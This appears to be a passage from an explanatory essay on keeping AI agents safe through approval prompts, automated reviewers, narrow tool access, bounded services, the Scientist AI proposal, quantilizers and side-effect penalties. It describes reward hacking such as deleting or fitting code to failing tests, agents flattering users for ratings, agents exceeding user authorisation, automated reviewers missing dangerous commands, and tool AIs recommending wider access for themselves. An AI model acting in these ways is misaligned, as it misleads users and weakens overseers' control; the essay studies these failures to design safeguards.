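Rules based on an agent's earlier actions work well against data leaks because the dangerous sequence of actions is easy to describe. They help less in the upgrade example, because an honest programmer would also read a failing test and then edit the code. Someone has to read the agent's edits to tell whether they are honest.

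### Approvals that people don't read

Developers have the agent ask a person for approval before it takes actions that are hard to undo. Codex, for example, always requires approval before it uses a connected app's tool labelled "destructive". This can prevent the agent from causing a permanent loss while completing a task, if the tool's maker labelled it correctly and the person reads the request.

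People often approve dangerous commands when an agent asks for permission. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in an earlier count and 97% in a later one. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates alone don't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

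The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers, and the refusal rate in real work may be higher. The drop over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, since the stakes did not fall during the session.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the burden of manual approval with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone to ask for approval. An automated reviewer rejected 7 of the 720. A person who has to read about a hundred requests to find one worth refusing will probably stop reading closely.

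Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users also turn the sandbox off, or permit every command that begins with "python". A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission prompts. Strict settings can therefore leave an agent with more access than moderate ones would, as one would expect from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle about ease of use.

If routine actions cause too many requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox to allow those actions, for example by letting the agent write to one more folder. This gives the agent slightly more access so that the remaining requests get more attention.

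Both companies also let a second model review requests in place of the user. Anthropic began making this the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In the study with paid testers, its reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The reviewer has to infer the user's goal from the same incomplete request as the agent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change, for instance, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

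People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of single requests. They may have rejected many plans out of preference rather than because they saw a danger, but they must have read them. In the upgrade, the developer likewise decides about a date format, a second library and the finished change, and never has to approve a test run.

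## Whether narrow tools make an imperfect goal safe

Developers restrict tools partly to contain accidents and attackers, and those reasons hold whatever goal an agent has. A more ambitious reason is that narrow tools might make up for a badly chosen goal. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The goals people give to agents are imperfect proxies.
2. A proxy does harm only through actions that separate it from the intended goal.
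3. Narrowing an agent's tools removes more of those actions than of the honest ones.
4. The removed actions do not return by another route.

If all four premises hold, narrow tools make an imperfect proxy safer. Hardly anyone disputes the first, since nobody can list everything they care about. Proving a theorem is almost an exception because a computer can check the proof, but someone still has to state the right theorem.

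How much safer narrow tools make an imperfect goal depends on the agent's skill. Suppose a task has ten shortcuts and an agent has a 5% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It finds at least one in about 40% of runs. If the developer restricts the agent's tools so that only one shortcut remains, the rate drops to 5%. An agent with a 60% chance of finding each shortcut finds at least one in nearly every run with ten available, and in 60% of runs with one. The restriction cuts the first agent's rate by a factor of about eight and the second's by a factor of less than two.

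### Bounded services and the Scientist AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes getting the benefits of advanced AI from many separate services, each with a bounded task, instead of from one general agent. A developer bounds a task by specifying its purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. Drexler's main example is a translation system, which takes in a text, produces a translation and stops. It may need deep knowledge of psychology or chemistry to translate well, but it uses that knowledge only to translate.

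Drexler therefore wants to limit what systems do, but not necessarily what they know. Where knowledge is a risk, a developer can withhold it from a component, which can't pass on information it never received, even if its inner workings are opaque. He thinks narrow services can still produce broad capability, because they can be combined and some can build new services.

He also argues that strong optimisation makes a bounded system safer, because a component that developers optimise for speed and cost as well as quality will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is a reasonable reply to the worry that a system will pursue aims unrelated to its task, but a poor one to reward hacking. Deleting a failing test is faster and cheaper than fixing the bug, so pressure for efficiency could favour the deletion.

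Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted the AI of the time quite well, although language models had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated. A chatbot that answers one question and stops resembles a bounded service, but a coding agent with a shell fits less well because it can do almost anything a command can do.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) discuss AI escaping human control, a much larger failure than a faked test result. They argue that an AI needs three things to be dangerous in this way: affordances (roughly, the actions it can take), goals and intelligence. Removing any one should prevent most such failures. For instance, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but can't act on the world.

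The proposed Scientist AI has no goals, and its only action is to estimate how probable an answer is. Its designers favor limiting what an AI can do, but they don't rely on that alone. They restrict both goals and actions because agency comes in degrees and they want a second safeguard in case the first is incomplete. The design mostly avoids the problem of an imperfect goal, since a system without goals has no proxy to pursue.

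*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a predictor. The training data would record most sources as claims someone made, not as facts, so that the predictor treats human goals as evidence about people instead of adopting them. Training would never reward an answer for what happens after people read it. Ordinary code that people can audit would do any planning, using the predictor to estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm.

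Suppose the predictor estimates a 1% chance of harm if the system does nothing and a 5% chance if it acts. The odds of harm rise from 1 to 99 to 1 to 19, about a fivefold increase, and the system withholds the action if the increase exceeds a set threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent that proposes to install a software patch. An agent supervised this way could have a fairly wide set of tools, because the safety would come from the check on each action.

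The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous with this check in place. The result doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The paper also specifies what relabelling the training data must achieve, but doesn't give a finished method for doing so.

### Harm through text alone

Whether the second premise is true depends on what counts as an action. It is false if only tool calls count, because an agent can separate approval from truth with words alone. People usually rate correct answers highly, but they also tend to like answers that agree with them, so an agent scored on ratings can raise its score by flattering them. Flattery can harm psychologically vulnerable users when it validates dangerous beliefs or plans, as the 2026 paper points out.

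If writing an answer counts as an action, the second premise still holds but the third is doubtful, because an agent that can write can flatter, however restricted its other tools are. When people measure a goal by approval, narrow tools may therefore leave the main shortcut available.

Drexler expects AI systems to have enormous scope to "please the people they harm". For systems that give advice, Drexler suggests optimising for results *given that the client follows the advice*, so that persuading more clients doesn't improve the system's score. Suppose an adviser can offer an honest plan worth 10 to clients who follow it, or an oversold plan worth 7. Half of clients would follow the honest plan, 90% would follow the oversold one, and rejected advice is worth nothing. If developers optimise the adviser for average results, it offers the oversold plan, because 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 is more than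 0.5 × 10 = 5. Under Drexler's remedy, it offers the honest plan, because 10 is more than 7.

The remedy requires a measure of results that doesn't depend on the client's opinion. A factory can compare its energy bills before and after it follows a plan. For comments on a poem, though, the only available measure may be how much the client likes them, which again rewards flattery. Drexler also concedes that competition may favour appealing advice over good advice.

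Even an accurate answer can change what it describes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of election predictions that influence the result. They add that a system trying to maximise its long-term accuracy might benefit from making the world more predictable. Their solution is to ask how likely an event would be if the system's answer had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it unread. The system then can't gain by choosing an answer for its effects, but the forecast may be wrong once people read it.

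### Restrictions that make honest work harder

The third premise holds for only some restrictions. In Thaman's benchmark, removing the grader's data barely hurt honest work, but hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench made agents worse at solvable tasks.

A restriction can also make an agent more likely to use the remaining shortcuts, since agents in Thaman's benchmark took more shortcuts when honest work became harder. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of runs, and a restriction that blocks half of those cheats also removes its debugger. Cheating would fall to 5% of runs, but if the extra difficulty doubles how often the agent uses the remaining shortcuts, the rate returns to 10%, and its honest repairs are worse. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is.

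The best reply is that narrow tools can still work well. Drexler recommends giving a system well-tested, specialised resources. Training a system with an efficient resource for a job puts little pressure on it to develop a substitute, and developers can see when it uses the resource. On this view, a developer would replace the shell with a debugger and a program that runs the tests, and probably add a way to report a faulty test.

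Narrowing an agent's tools works well for a routine library upgrade, where the developer knows what honest work involves. It works less well when an agent has to track down an unfamiliar fault, because the developer can't tell in advance which tools the agent will need. Such tasks may also be hard to score, so access is hardest to narrow in some of the cases where a bad proxy makes narrowing most desirable.

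### How removed actions return

An agent may be able to use a more general tool to do something it was forbidden to do. ChatGPT, for example, has several routes to a user's Google Drive. Bengio and colleagues warn that even limiting an AI to the internet restricts it less than it seems, because human hackers do a lot of damage from a keyboard and the head of an organisation could do their whole job remotely.

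A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, whichever tool it uses, but the agent can still affect the world through the people who read its output.

Holden Karnofsky, who defended "tool AI" in the early 2010s, sees the user as the safeguard. He compares such an AI to Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Unlike an agent, which would also carry out the plan, a tool leaves the user free to reject it and has no goal that it could advance by tricking the user.

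*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes this defence and replies that people ask for directions in order to follow them. When thousands of drivers take the same advice, they change the traffic and sometimes make it worse, although the program controls no cars. People also check a tool's advice less as they come to trust it, and a summary of a plan may leave out the plan's main drawback.

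*Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan a tool AI can find may be to use the AI itself as an agent. The person asking for the plan may have no better resource than the AI, so a tool that honestly looks for the most effective plan could recommend giving itself wider access.

Requiring a person to carry out an action protects others only if that person understands what they are about to do. In the gym booking example, suppose Andrew's assistant had only been able to give advice, and had told him he could move up the waiting list by cancelling another member's place. He would have had to decide to cancel it himself, and might well have refused. If the assistant had instead written him a script called "move up the waiting list", he would probably have run it without knowing that it cancelled someone's place.

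Drexler replies that people can keep the large decisions. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, with estimates of their costs and risks, and strategic choices are seldom so urgent that nobody has time to read the options. Claude Code's users rejected far more of its plans than of its single requests, which gives this some support. But a single request can delete a database, so people can't safely ignore all the small decisions.

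Someone can also turn a tool into an agent on purpose. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, a user could ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do next to reach some goal, have a program take that action, feed back the result and ask again. They propose a second Scientist AI that blocks dangerous questions and answers, and say that it must be at least as capable as the system it guards. They also stress that technical measures are not enough without laws and international agreements.

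### Pressure towards wider access

People may widen an agent's access even if they believe narrow access is safer. Gwern argues that a human step limits the economic gain from faster AI. Suppose a job takes ten minutes of AI work and ten minutes of human checking. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the total drops from 20 minutes to 11. Dropping the check would have made the original job twice as fast, but it now makes the job eleven times as fast, cutting it from 11 minutes to one. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise attributes AI companies' work on agents to business sense and user demand.

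Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tool AIs because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. He offers a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool AI if it has learned when acting doesn't help, since it can then decline to act.

Like step 1 of the formal argument about sets *S* and *T*, the proof covers only the best available score, not what the user actually gets. But it helps explain why buyers who compare systems by their scores will tend to prefer agents.

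Drexler expects the pressure to be weaker. He accepts that speed favours direct AI control in missile guidance and financial trading, but thinks leaders will want to keep strategic decisions for themselves. He also argues that general agents offer little that a wide range of services couldn't provide. Stein measured growth in general-purpose tools, which suggests Gwern was more accurate about everyday software. Gwern does allow that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change. Neither forecast bears on whether narrow access is safer while it lasts.

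### Better goals and training

To narrow an agent's tools, a developer has to know which actions the job requires and have a system that enforces the limits. The developer doesn't need to describe the goal precisely or know how the agent chooses its actions. All methods that leave the agent with wide tool access require more than narrowing does.

Improving the goal requires someone who can recognise good work in the situations the agent will face. Drexler suggests training models to predict human approval from news, history, law, fiction and other records of how people judge actions. He notes that such a model can predict whether people would approve of the consequences a planner expects, but may miss those nobody foresaw.

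Training also has to carry over to new situations. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a badly specified goal from a correctly specified goal that an AI learns wrongly. An AI that has learned the wrong goal behaves well in training but differently after deployment. For example, a model trained not to edit tests might learn only that rule and not the broader rule against faking success. The Claude 5.5 models that Ghosh tested left no edited tests behind but still fitted their code to incorrect tests, which is at least consistent with having learned only the narrower rule.

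### Limited optimisation

Another approach is to stop the agent from always choosing the highest-scoring action. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as how often people take each action in the same situation. It ranks those actions by the proxy and picks one at random from, say, the top 10% or 1%.

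Suppose the base distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely attempts by programmers to fix a bug. In one of them, the programmer deleted the failing tests, which gets the highest proxy score but has no value for the goal. The 1,000 attempts have an average value of 0.50. The 99 attempts with the next-highest proxy scores are honest repairs with an average value of 0.90, and the best nine of those average 0.95.

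| How the agent chooses | Chance of deleting the tests | Average value for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 0.89 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 0.86 |
| Always the highest score | 100% | 0 |

Picking from the top 10% makes any action at most ten times as likely as in the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times the base level, or a hundred times for the top 1%. In this example, the agent gets most of the proxy's benefit without losing any tools.

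The guarantee is weaker when harmful actions are more common in the base distribution. If 50 of the 1,000 programmers had deleted the tests, those attempts would fill half of the top 10%, and the quantilizer would delete the tests half the time. *When to use quantilization* states the method's assumption that designers may forget some failures when they write the score but are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

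*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the problem with a small set of possible outputs whose true rewards are known. Outputs drawn from the base distribution had an average true reward of 0.31. With one proxy, an optimiser restricted to a limited family of policies raised this to 0.60, while an unrestricted one peaked at about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40. A second proxy overrated an output that was easy to reach from the base distribution. Under that proxy, even the restricted optimiser lowered the true reward to 0.04, while its proxy score was 0.87. Taking the best-scoring of several random outputs, which is similar to quantilizing, also did worse than the base.

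Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, according to MIRI. In the programming example, an agent that picks from the top 10% deletes the tests in 1% of its choices. If it makes 100 independent choices, it has a 63% chance of deleting the tests at least once, compared with about 10% for an agent that imitates the programmers. This is a serious weakness for agents that make hundreds of tool calls.

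New tools are a problem for quantilizers, as they are for Laidlaw and colleagues' reference policy. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to one participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter.

### Penalties for side effects

Developers can also charge the agent for disturbing things unrelated to its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

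task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose breaking a vase and breaking eggs each count as a deviation of 0.1, and β is 20, so each lowers the agent's score by 2 points. An agent that would save 1 point by walking through the vase walks around it. An agent that earns 10 points for an omelette still breaks the eggs. A flat ban on irreversible changes would also have prevented the omelette.

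The choice of baseline can cause bad behaviour. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test, such an agent took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a diner couldn't eat it. If the agent instead compares the world with what would have happened had it done nothing, it may undo its own good work. Another agent earned its reward by lifting a vase off a belt, then put the vase back so that it would break, because it would have broken without the agent.

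Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. They measure the difference by how much harder the action makes it to reach other possible states of the world, so breaking a hundred vases gets a larger penalty than breaking one. They tested this only in simple grid worlds and don't present it as a complete solution.

Penalizing an agent for irreversible changes assumes that it can predict what would happen if it did nothing and which states its action would put out of reach. The penalty also does little to prevent damage that can be undone. If a project's history keeps a copy of every file, an agent would face little penalty for deleting tests, because someone could restore them. The penalty would be much larger for deleting PocketOS's storage volume, but only if the agent knew that the volume held the live database. With a token that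 worked only for web domains, the deletion request would have failed even if the agent didn't know this.
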